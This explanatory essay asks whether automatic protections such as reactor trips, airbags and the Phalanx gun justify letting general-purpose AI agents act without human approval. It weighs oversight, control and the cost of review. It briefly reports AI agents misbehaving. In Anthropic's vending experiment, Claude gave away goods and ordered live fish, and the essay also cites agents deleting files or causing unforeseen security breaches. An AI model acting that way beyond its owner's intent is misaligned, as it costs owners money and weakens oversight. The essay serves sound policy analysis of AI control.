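# Whether fast protective automation justifies autonomy for general-purpose AI agents

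## The two kinds of machine being compared

*Reflex protection* is automation that detects a dangerous condition and carries out a fixed protective action faster than a person could. Nuclear reactors, power grids, cars and aircraft all have it. A *general-purpose agent* is an AI system that takes an open-ended goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools or machines. Companies have sold such agents to the public only since about 2024, and there is still no settled view of how much *unsupervised action* (action that no person approves beforehand or can stop in time) they should be allowed. The *precedent argument* is that society already lets reactors shut themselves down without human approval, so it has accepted unsupervised machine action, and AI agents may therefore act unsupervised too.

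### An automatic reactor shutdown

A pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, has control rods hanging above its core that contain a material that absorbs neutrons. While the rods are out of the core, the neutrons from each splitting atom go on to split others, but the chain reaction dies away once the rods are fully in. Electromagnetic latches hold the rods up, so keeping them out of the core requires a constant supply of electricity.

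Suppose the pumps that push water through the core lose power. The flow drops, the water heats up, and within seconds the fuel could start to overheat. Sensors track the flow and a handful of other quantities, including the neutron level (which shows how much power the core is producing), the coolant's temperature and pressure, and the water level in the steam generators. Each important quantity typically has three or four sensors, and each sensor feeds its own electronic channel. A channel only compares its reading with a fixed limit, called a setpoint, and votes for a shutdown when the reading crosses it.

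Once two channels agree, the logic opens large switches on the supply line to the latches. This cuts the current, so the latches release and the rods fall into the core under their own weight in roughly two or three seconds. All of this happens without any action from the control room. This protective action is called a *trip*, a term also used for other protective actions, such as opening a circuit breaker on a power line.

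Fission has almost stopped, but radioactive decay still heats the core, at first with about 6 or 7 percent of full power, so water must keep moving through it for a long time. With that cooling in place, the plant is in a *safe state*, meaning people can leave it as it is without further harm while they decide what to do. The trip stays in force even if the reading that caused it returns to normal. Returning to normal operation requires a deliberate human *reset*, in which the operators find out what happened, clear the signal, close the switches and draw the rods out in stages.

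The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a plant's operating company to notify it within four hours of any unplanned trip of a running reactor and to send a written report within 60 days. These requirements apply even if the trip turns out to have been needless.

The vote requires two of the four channels to agree because a protective system can fail in opposite ways. It can carry out a *false trip*, a protective action when there is no danger, or it can fail to act on a *demand*, an occasion that calls for the protective action. The chance that it fails to act when a demand occurs is its *probability of failure on demand*. If any one channel could trip the reactor alone, a single faulty sensor would shut the plant down unnecessarily. If all four had to agree, a single dead sensor would block the shutdown.

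Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm. (These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe a real plant.) A two-out-of-four vote misses the danger only if at least three channels miss it, which has a chance of about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. A false trip requires at least two simultaneous false alarms, which has a chance of about 6 × 0.01², or six in ten thousand. Both figures are far lower than a single channel's one in a hundred, but the calculations hold only if the channels fail independently. If one flood or design mistake can disable all four, the chance of a missed shutdown is at least the chance of that event, however many channels the designers add.

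### What US law requires of a protection system

American regulators made these engineering practices conditions for a licence. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a draft of its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* in July 1967 and adopted a revised set of 55 criteria in 1971. The criteria remain in federal regulations as Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10, where they set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants of familiar design and serve as guidance for other types. Criteria 20 to 24 cover the system that trips the reactor.

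Under US law, Criterion 20 requires every plant of this kind to have a system that acts without waiting for human approval. The system must start the shutdown equipment automatically so that the fuel stays within its design limits during "anticipated operational occurrences". It must also sense accidents and start the emergency equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission defined anticipated operational occurrences as conditions that designers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as the loss of all outside power.

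Criterion 21 covers reliability and testing. No single failure may disable the protective function, where a single failure means any event that leaves a component unable to do its safety job. Several breakdowns with one cause count as a single failure. Operators must be able to test the channels one at a time while the reactor runs. Taking a channel out of service must not leave the system below its minimum redundancy unless operators can show acceptable reliability some other way.

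Criterion 22, on independence, addresses the flood problem. It requires that natural disasters, maintenance work and accident conditions not disable the redundant channels in a way that loses the protective function. Designers must also use diversity as far as is practical, for instance channels that measure different quantities or contain different components. The Commission's introduction to the criteria lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which it had not yet worked out specific requirements.

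Criterion 23 covers failures of the protection system itself. If the system loses power, is disconnected, or is exposed to extreme heat, fire, steam, water or radiation, it must fail into a safe state or into another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable. The hanging control rods are the classic example of a safe failure, since a power cut drops them. The second option exists because the same protection system also starts emergency pumps, which provide no protection when they are off.

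Finally, Criterion 24 separates the protection system from the automation that continuously adjusts a plant's power and temperature. After a fault in that automation, or in a sensor that both systems share, the protection system must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. Designers must also limit connections between the two systems.

All of this depends on *advance specification*, which means that the people who answer for the result set the trigger and the response before operation begins. An engineer can point to the number at which the reactor trips and the analysis that justifies it. An applicant for a construction permit must state the principal design criteria and how the design relates to them. The regulator then requires assurance that the detailed design and construction meet those criteria before it issues an operating licence.

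### Other devices of the same family

Reactors are the most heavily regulated example, but most people live closer to the others. Response times vary by model, and the ones below are typical.

An airbag's control unit reads accelerometers and fires the inflator about 15 to 30 milliseconds after a serious crash begins, and the bag is full a few hundredths of a second later. A protective relay monitors the current and voltage on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a short circuit. On a high-voltage line, the whole process usually takes less than a tenth of a second. Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to estimate the time left before a collision and, if the driver has not reacted, begins to brake within a few tenths of a second. An implanted defibrillator is slower. It detects a lethal heart rhythm, charges a capacitor and delivers a shock after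 about 10 to 20 seconds, by which time the patient may well be unconscious.

Each of these devices has an *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which its makers or regulators allow it to act. Many emergency-braking systems, for example, work only above a minimum speed.

### The loop inside a general-purpose agent

OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, are a late-2026 example of the other kind of machine. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, a user gives a Dot a goal and lets it work without direction at every step. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. OpenAI opened the service to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which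 accounts the user connects.

An agent like this is a language model running in a loop. Software gives the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model reads these and writes a plan or just the next step. An ordinary program then carries out that step, for example by opening a web page or searching a mailbox. The result goes into the record, the model checks it against the goal, and the loop starts again. The loop ends when the model marks the job as done, when the next step requires an answer from the user, or when something outside the loop stops it.

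OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an everyday example of the loop. A Dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. The model worked out both the trigger and the response from what it read. No engineer at OpenAI wrote a rule about televisions or set the price drop that should prompt a refund request. A different shop policy would have led to different steps.

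So far, agents make no purchases unsupervised. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase and keeps the card details from the agent. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI intends to give agents more control over time, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

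For other actions the answer is less clear. A Dot without a task may look for ways to help, but only with read-only access to the owner's apps. When it has a task, any action that could touch the owner's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review, which is not necessarily done by a person. In its developer documentation, OpenAI uses the same name for a mode in which ChatGPT reviews requests for further access, and warns that the review can make mistakes. A monitoring system can also pause or stop the agent, and the owner can open the Dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. Riley mentions an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before it sent anything.

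How closely the same software is supervised can therefore vary widely between accounts, depending on the settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page about connected apps in general rather than Dots in particular, lists four settings. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. Under the most permissive, it performs every supported action without further prompts. OpenAI labels that setting as carrying elevated risk and offers it only for some individual apps or accounts.

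### Five levels of agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define AI agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", where the same action can have different results. They sort systems into five levels by how much of the program's course the model determines and how much its developers set in advance. They argue that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

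| Level, from lowest to highest | What the model does | Who is in control, according to Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | People |
| Router | Picks which of several ready-made paths the program takes | People determine how functions work; the system determines when they run |
| Tool call | Picks a function and the inputs to it | People determine what functions do; the system determines how they run |
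| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what the next step is | People determine which functions exist; the system determines which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system |

The highest level seemed more remote in early 2025 than it does now. Ordinary coding agents write and run programs all day, which makes them fully autonomous by the table's wording. In the body of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues use a stricter definition, referring to systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, an agent's autonomy depends largely on the restrictions placed on it. OpenAI says that its coding agent, by default, works inside one folder and asks before it uses the internet or goes outside that folder. Under a setting called "Full access", it can edit any file on the computer and run commands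 with a network connection "without your approval". An agent in the default mode arguably falls short of the stricter definition, while one with full access comes very close. A user can switch between the two in a settings menu.

The scale does not record whether a person approves each action or how much harm an action could do, and both matter for the precedent argument. A coding agent that writes a ten-line script in a sealed-off folder reaches the highest level. An agent that only chooses among ready-made tools, including its owner's email account, ranks one level lower but could easily do more damage.

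A reactor's protection system has no place on the scale because it contains no learned model. The closest level would be the lowest, the simple processor, where people have settled the program's whole course. Yet nobody approves an emergency shutdown, and nobody could stop the control rods once they are falling. "Autonomous" can mean acting without permission or choosing what to do. The reactor's system acts entirely without permission but makes no choices. A Dot that buys groceries chooses the shop and the items, but waits for a fingerprint to approve the purchase.

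## The argument from precedent and the reply to it

People who make the precedent argument start from society's comfort with machines that act without permission but make no choices, and extend it to machines that do choose. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Society accepts some machines that act unsupervised.
2. What makes those machines acceptable is that they act better than a supervising human would.
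3. General-purpose agents act better than a supervising human would, or soon will.
4. So unsupervised general-purpose agents are acceptable, or soon will be.

Step 1 is clearly true of reactors. The conclusion follows only if step 2 means that acting better is enough by itself to justify autonomy. If a machine must also meet other conditions, an agent could outperform its supervisor at everything and still not qualify for autonomy.

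Step 3 depends on the supervisor as much as on the agent. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, recounts the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while she was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It detected the need to brake hard 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber had switched emergency braking off to prevent erratic driving. The company was relying on a safety driver who, according to the police, had most likely spent the previous twenty minutes watching a television singing contest.

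An agent can easily outperform an inattentive supervisor, but outperforming an attentive one is much harder, and people who argue from precedent need to say which they mean. The crash doesn't much help the case for general autonomy either, since the driving software also performed badly. The emergency braking, which might have saved Herzberg, is reflex protection.

### What one accepted case can prove

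Taken literally, the slogan "always keep a human in the loop" means that no machine may act until a person approves. The automatic reactor trip is an accepted exception, since it shuts down a reactor without waiting for approval. One such exception is enough to refute a rule about every machine, whether or not reactors resemble AI agents.

A more ambitious argument uses the precedent to shift the burden of proof. If society lets reactors act unsupervised, anyone who refuses agents the same freedom must explain why. This is fair, because like cases should be treated alike, but an objector can meet the demand by naming a difference and explaining why it matters. The demand also doesn't settle who must show that a particular machine is safe. With a reactor, the company that wants to run it must satisfy the regulator before it gets a licence. Developers who cite reactors as a precedent would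 have to accept the same arrangement.

The most ambitious conclusion is that any agent that does better than its supervisor may act alone. Reactor trips cannot establish this, however many are cited, because every acceptable trip both acts better than a supervising human and has a trigger and response that people fixed in advance. These cases fit the rule that acting better is enough to make autonomy acceptable, but they fit equally well the rule that the two features together are enough. If an agent acts better than a supervising human but people did not fix its trigger and response in advance, the first rule makes its autonomy acceptable, while the second leaves the question open.

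Adding protective relays and airbags to the list changes nothing, because they have F too. Only an accepted machine that has B and lacks F could separate the rules. (Driverless taxis may be one.)

### Relevant similarity

Scientists often reason from a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one, so philosophers of science have studied this kind of reasoning for decades. Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) compares billiard balls with gas molecules. Both move and collide, which Hesse called the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colours and molecules don't, which is part of the negative analogy. Features that nobody has checked yet make up the neutral analogy.

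A long list of shared features proves little by itself. Hesse required that the shared features be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the feature the scientist hopes to infer. She also required that the two cases not differ in anything essential to that link.

People judge acceptability on the basis of reasons, so the more general test in Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) fits better than looking for a causal link. Whoever draws the analogy must first state the prior association, Bartha's term for how the known features support the conclusion in the familiar case. There must then be some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, and the two cases must not differ in any feature that was important to that connection.

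US regulators wrote many of the reasons for trusting a reactor's automatic protection system into Criteria 20 to 24, which are public. Only Criterion 20 concerns acting without waiting for a person. Step 2 of the precedent argument leaves out everything the other four require, such as testing and safe failure.

But a defender of agents can reasonably reply that the regulators may ultimately have wanted only a machine that reliably does better than the operators. Fixed limits and spare channels may have been the best way to get such a machine and to know that it was reliable. If so, an agent that achieves the same reliability by other means should also qualify, provided its developers can prove it.

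How well this answer works depends on why people object to autonomy. Chesterman separates the practical problem of managing risk from the moral question of whether a machine should make certain decisions at all, with killing in war as the main example. Chesterman also identifies a problem of legitimacy when public authorities hand their powers to algorithms. Better performance lowers the risk, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a human official must answer for the decision to refuse a person's benefits, however accurate the algorithm is.

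### How courts limit a precedent

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a lower court must follow a higher court's decisions. But no two cases have identical facts, so a judge may *distinguish* an earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters.

Legal philosophers disagree about what a court does when it distinguishes a precedent. Joseph Raz, in *The Authority of Law* (1979), described distinguishing as narrowing the earlier rule. The judge adds a condition to it, and the narrower rule must still justify the earlier result. Grant Lamond, in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005), denied that a precedent lays down a general rule of this sort. He argued that the later court must treat the earlier decision as correct on its own facts, and then consider whether the new facts give a good reason for a different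 result.

On either account, a person can accept the reactor trip and reject the unsupervised agent without contradiction. On Raz's account, they can narrow the rule "a machine may act alone if it does better than its operator" by adding "and people fixed its trigger and response in advance", a condition the reactor trip still meets. On Lamond's account, the reactor decision was right for a machine with a fixed trigger, and an agent's freedom to choose its own steps is a new fact for people to weigh.

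However, an objector has to identify a relevant difference between agents and protective systems. Pointing out that an agent runs on software doesn't help, because some reactor protection systems do too. An objector who cites the agent's freedom to choose has to explain why that freedom matters, perhaps because nobody can test a response before the agent invents it.

Social practices also don't bind people the way precedents bind courts. A lower-court judge must follow a binding precedent even if the judge thinks it was a mistake, but an objector may also argue that society should never have accepted some of its existing automation.

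### What "society accepts" means

Step 1 is that society accepts certain machines, but acceptance can mean different things. Licensing is the most demanding kind. A nuclear regulator, for example, examines a particular design for a stated purpose, records its reasons and can withdraw permission. A licence is strong evidence that a machine is acceptable, but it covers only the machine and the use the regulator examined.

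A patient who receives an implanted defibrillator gives informed consent, knowing that it may deliver a painful and possibly needless shock, because the alternative is worse. The patient also bears nearly all the consequences. The owner of an AI agent can consent to the risk of losing money or files, but the agent may also affect people who haven't consented, by writing to colleagues, sharing a friend's address or placing an order with a small business.

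The weakest kind of precedent is habit. Email providers let spam filters hide messages that no person has read, and most users have never thought about it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention a more serious example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Automated high-frequency trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. New curbs followed, including circuit breakers that pause trading. Markets had used fast automated trading for years before the crash, but that didn't show its safeguards were adequate.

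Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool from Epic, a health-records company, that predicted which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The tool only raised alerts and left treatment to people, so it isn't a precedent for unsupervised action, but it does show that a system's adoption may be weak evidence of its quality.

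Legal sale can also be mistaken for licensing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the European Union's AI Act, but not necessarily as high-risk systems, to which most of the Act's substantive obligations apply. Legislators have also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A company may therefore lawfully sell an agent in Europe that no authority has judged fit to act alone.

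Reactors have the strong kind of acceptance. Any acceptance general-purpose agents have so far comes mostly from their owners' consent and from habit, so the number of people who already use them adds little to the argument from precedent.

### Keeping the fast part narrow

Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from reactor control. They argue that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas of life. For the few real-world tasks that demand superhuman speed, they say, engineers know how to make "tightly scoped automated tools" that handle only the fast part, while people keep control of the whole system. A reactor fits this description because the trip is automatic and operators decide whether to restart the reactor. On this reading, the precedent supports automating one urgent task and leaving the rest to people.

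Their claim that such tasks are few is partly a forecast, and agents have become far more capable since 2025. But reasoning better than its owner doesn't put an agent under a deadline. If it can wait ten minutes for an answer, its owner can still read the plan, and the reason for skipping that step has to be convenience or cost. Those can be good reasons, but an automatic trip is justified because a person would respond too late.

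Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose having a person approve every action, which they call an extreme form of oversight. They argue that in most settings, either reviewers end up approving actions without real scrutiny or systems that require approval lose out to less safe competitors. They prefer methods in between, such as audits, live monitoring, limits on what an agent can access, and fail-safes that put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. So they would let many individual actions proceed without approval while people keep control of the system as a whole.

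The weak point is whether people will keep that control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, supported by regulation, to do much to preserve it, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They also admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from end to end. An owner who gains the convenience may not be the one harmed by the mistakes, in which case the market won't correct them by itself.

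### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues oppose the general licence more strongly. They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and grouped the benefits and risks by values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They then considered how each benefit and risk changes as an agent gains autonomy. They conclude that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control.

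Part of their argument is that each step an agent takes may look harmless while the whole sequence does damage that nobody predicted. An agent with ordinary access to a computer can also delete files or use a stored credit card just as its owner would, so a warning system may detect nothing unusual. At the four lower levels of their scale, developers control which code the agent can run and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. But an agent that writes and runs its own code can cause security breaches that its developers never foresaw.

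Critics of the argument also cite a case from 1980, when US warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared the warning systems and found that the alarm was false. If a machine had been free to retaliate on its own, the same fault could have started a nuclear war.

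This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it's compatible with automatic reactor shutdown. An unnecessary shutdown loses a power company some electricity, while a mistaken retaliation could kill millions of people. The two precedents support opposite conclusions mainly because of this difference, and the stakes of most of what a personal agent does fall somewhere in between.

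Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy usually appeal to its benefits. Some hope that strong AI will offset human error and irrationality, which resembles step 2 of the precedent argument, and others hope that it will help to solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which usefulness and efficiency can rise with autonomy. Their argument is better read as saying that the extra benefit of moving from semi-autonomy to full autonomy doesn't justify the loss of control. Because they accept semi-autonomous agents, refuting the rule "never without a human" doesn't refute their position.

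### Letting agents earn autonomy

Many researchers and developers now take a middle position, in which people make decisions at chosen points, especially before irreversible or high-stakes actions. As agents carry out longer chains of actions, a person can no longer approve each one, and people who see too many approval requests start to accept them without reading. An agent's owner can relax the requirements once the agent has proved reliable, so its autonomy would depend on its own record far more than on the reactor's.

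It is hard to know how far that record extends. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in the company's office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", did substantially better there. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

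Those were models from 2025, and better ones have replaced them. The change of customers would still be a problem for anyone who relies on a track record, because success in the first office did little to predict success in the second. This is less of a problem for a reactor trip, because its task stays the same and its designers have limited the conditions it must handle.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar assumption in the EU's AI Act. Its drafters tacitly assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company involved has a definite role. Agents that adapt and pick up new tools fit these assumptions poorly. An agent might earn permission to handle invoices and then gain access to its owner's bank account a month later. Its record with invoices would be a poor guide to what it does with the account.

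### A military exemption with written limits

The US military has had to decide how far such a precedent extends. Some of its warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, exempts certain defensive weapons of this sort from its most senior review but defines the exemption narrowly.

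The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before formal development begins, such a weapon normally needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it.

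The exemption for local defence applies only if an operator supervises the weapon and its targets are objects such as missiles, not people. The weapon must be defending a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, and the attack must be time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defences. (A related exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles on operations.) A weapon that hunts for enemy tanks doesn't qualify for the local-defence exemption just because it has to act quickly.

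Even exempt weapons must go through rigorous verification and realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. They must keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Officials also have to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, and the Department of Defense wants this done before development and again before fielding.

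The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but doesn't have to control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon may operate autonomously and fire without separate approval for each shot, while a person remains responsible for the decision to use it in that place.

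US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), so the exemption doesn't separate legal weapons from forbidden ones. A weapon outside the exemptions can still go ahead if senior officials approve it. The defensive precedent gives weapons that closely resemble it an easier route to approval, while others need a fresh decision.

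The same principle applies when an approved weapon changes. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original senior approval no longer covers them, the weapon needs a new review before development and another before fielding. A general-purpose agent would trigger a rule like this constantly, because people buy it to move between tasks and surroundings.

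These limits may not last. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared.

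That article describes a case that the existing definitions don't resolve. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but it's unclear whether the drones may now search the area for each tank separately.

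## Speed: when no human could act in time

The Phalanx gun may fire by itself because its crew has only seconds to respond, and airbags and reactor trips have tight deadlines too. Many people who argue from precedent therefore say that a machine has to act alone when a person is too slow to approve its action. A commentator in the Future of Life Institute's *human control principle* makes this point about automated trading and military drones, where events move faster than people can react. The commentator is happy for machines to make the decisions people would make with enough data and time, and wants people to step in when they don't. But a person who is too slow to approve an action is usually too slow to step in as well.

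### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw the speed of machines as a reason for caution. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People might eventually work out how such a machine chose its moves, but perhaps only long after it had finished, when their criticism would be too late to change anything.

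An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their limbs. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who finds out too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine is too fast, in the sense that worried Wiener, if it can do the damage before someone who could stop it finds out, even if, like the factory, it does nothing that has to happen in milliseconds. An agent that works overnight while its owner sleeps could easily do that.

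Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they can't interrupt "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Speed therefore raises the standard a machine has to meet. The bottle factory fell short because its owner asked for the wrong thing and it did exactly that. A reactor trip can meet a high standard because its purpose is simple.

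Wiener's standard is too strict if taken literally. Nobody can be quite sure that an airbag will never fire by mistake, but cars are safer with airbags than without them. Deciding whether to automate requires weighing the risk that a person will act too slowly against the risk that a machine will act wrongly, and Wiener offered no method for doing that.

### Who decides during a take-off

In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, worked out such a method for one of the most hurried decisions in aviation, whether to stop when an engine fails as the aircraft accelerates down the runway. Each take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the engine fails below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

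The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to slow down. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the alert itself may be false. Inagaki notes in the original paper, from 2000, that every year aircraft run off the end of the runway after needless aborts.

Inagaki's model compares the expected loss when the pilot has the final say with the expected loss when the computer has it. It includes the chance of a false alert, the chance that the pilot misreads the situation or hesitates, and the losses from wrong and late decisions. Neither arrangement is always better. The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation.

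This supports the argument from speed, since it shows that a machine should sometimes have authority despite the usual preference for leaving it with humans. Inagaki also quotes the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out in 1988 that people who most need an automated aid are likely to have the least attention to spare for managing it. But the computer's authority in this case lasts a second or two and covers one choice between two known options. A few seconds earlier in the take-off, the decision belongs to the pilot under the same analysis.

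Better displays can also make people faster. Pilots have to interpret an "Engine failure" message, which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki suggested that the display also show "Go" or "Abort". In later experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

Some arrangements fall between prior approval and full autonomy. A system on some combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. An agent could give its owner a similar chance to object, for instance by announcing a deletion ten minutes in advance. This would help only if the owner was likely to see the message.

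### Warning the driver or braking for them

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, apply similar reasoning to cars. They consider a driver who hasn't reacted when the car ahead brakes hard. A computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

Automatic braking and a warning both require the computer to recognise the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking. The warning also requires the driver to respond in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises the danger 95 percent of the time and notices the driver's inaction 99 percent of the time, while drivers respond in time to 70 percent of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent, of the accidents. The warning prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70, or about 66 percent. Braking prevents more accidents whenever drivers respond to fewer than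 100 percent of warnings.

However, the computer will wrongly detect danger on a clear road equally often whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically. The mistake is more dangerous if the car brakes, because the vehicle behind may hit it. The computer could wait for more information and make fewer mistakes, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic action therefore has the greatest advantage over a warning when time is short and the computer is rarely wrong.

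Inagaki and colleagues also found in simulator tests that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, and resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Emergency braking also has the advantage that nearly every driver wants the same thing at that moment, whereas an agent may not be able to guess reliably which flight its owner wants to book or which email they want to send.

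### When a review is worth its cost

A simple model shows how much of the case for autonomy comes from speed. Suppose an owner is deciding whether a person should review an agent's action before the agent takes it. Let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action in the time available, and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let *D* be the loss caused by the delay and *R* the cost of the review.

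Without a review, the average loss is q × L. With one, it falls to q × (1 − c) × L, but the owner also pays D + R. The review is therefore worthwhile when

q × c × L > D + R

The left side is the average saving from the review. Here are three cases, again with illustrative numbers:

| Action | q | c | L | Average saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airbag fires | Any value | 0 | Serious injury or death | Nothing |
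| An agent deletes a company's database | 0.01 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| An agent takes a routine step | 0.01 | 0.5 | $20 | $0.10 |

An airbag's control unit has a few hundredths of a second to act, which is less time than a person needs to react. No reviewer could catch a mistake in time, so human review would not prevent any harm, however much is at stake.

This doesn't prove that the machine should act alone, because people can also decide not to use it. Airbags are worth having because they save far more people than they injure. A machine that often made disastrous mistakes would be a bad idea even if nobody could review its decisions in time. When c is zero, the average loss is q × L, so the designers have to make mistakes rarer or less harmful. Wiener advised making them extremely rare.

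For the database, by contrast, R is $20 if an engineer who costs the company $120 an hour spends ten minutes on the review. The review pays for itself unless a ten-minute delay costs more than $4,980, and a company can nearly always wait ten minutes to delete a database.

For the routine step, the result is close. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took an average of 142 seconds to decide on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. At $45 an hour, eight seconds costs ten cents, which uses up the whole saving. Some people's time is cheaper, but the calculation leaves out the interruption and the time the agent spends waiting for an answer. Yan's participants also blocked about 6 percent of the steps their task required.

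Speed affects the formula only through c, because a reviewer with too little time catches nothing, and through D, because some delays are harmful. Most of what an agent does, such as opening a web page or renaming a file, could wait eight seconds without harm. Owners can reasonably skip reviewing these steps because the stakes are low, not because the steps are urgent. Reactor trips are a poor precedent for them, since people accept automatic trips despite very high stakes. Reactor trips are an equally poor precedent for deleting a database, which has no comparable deadline.

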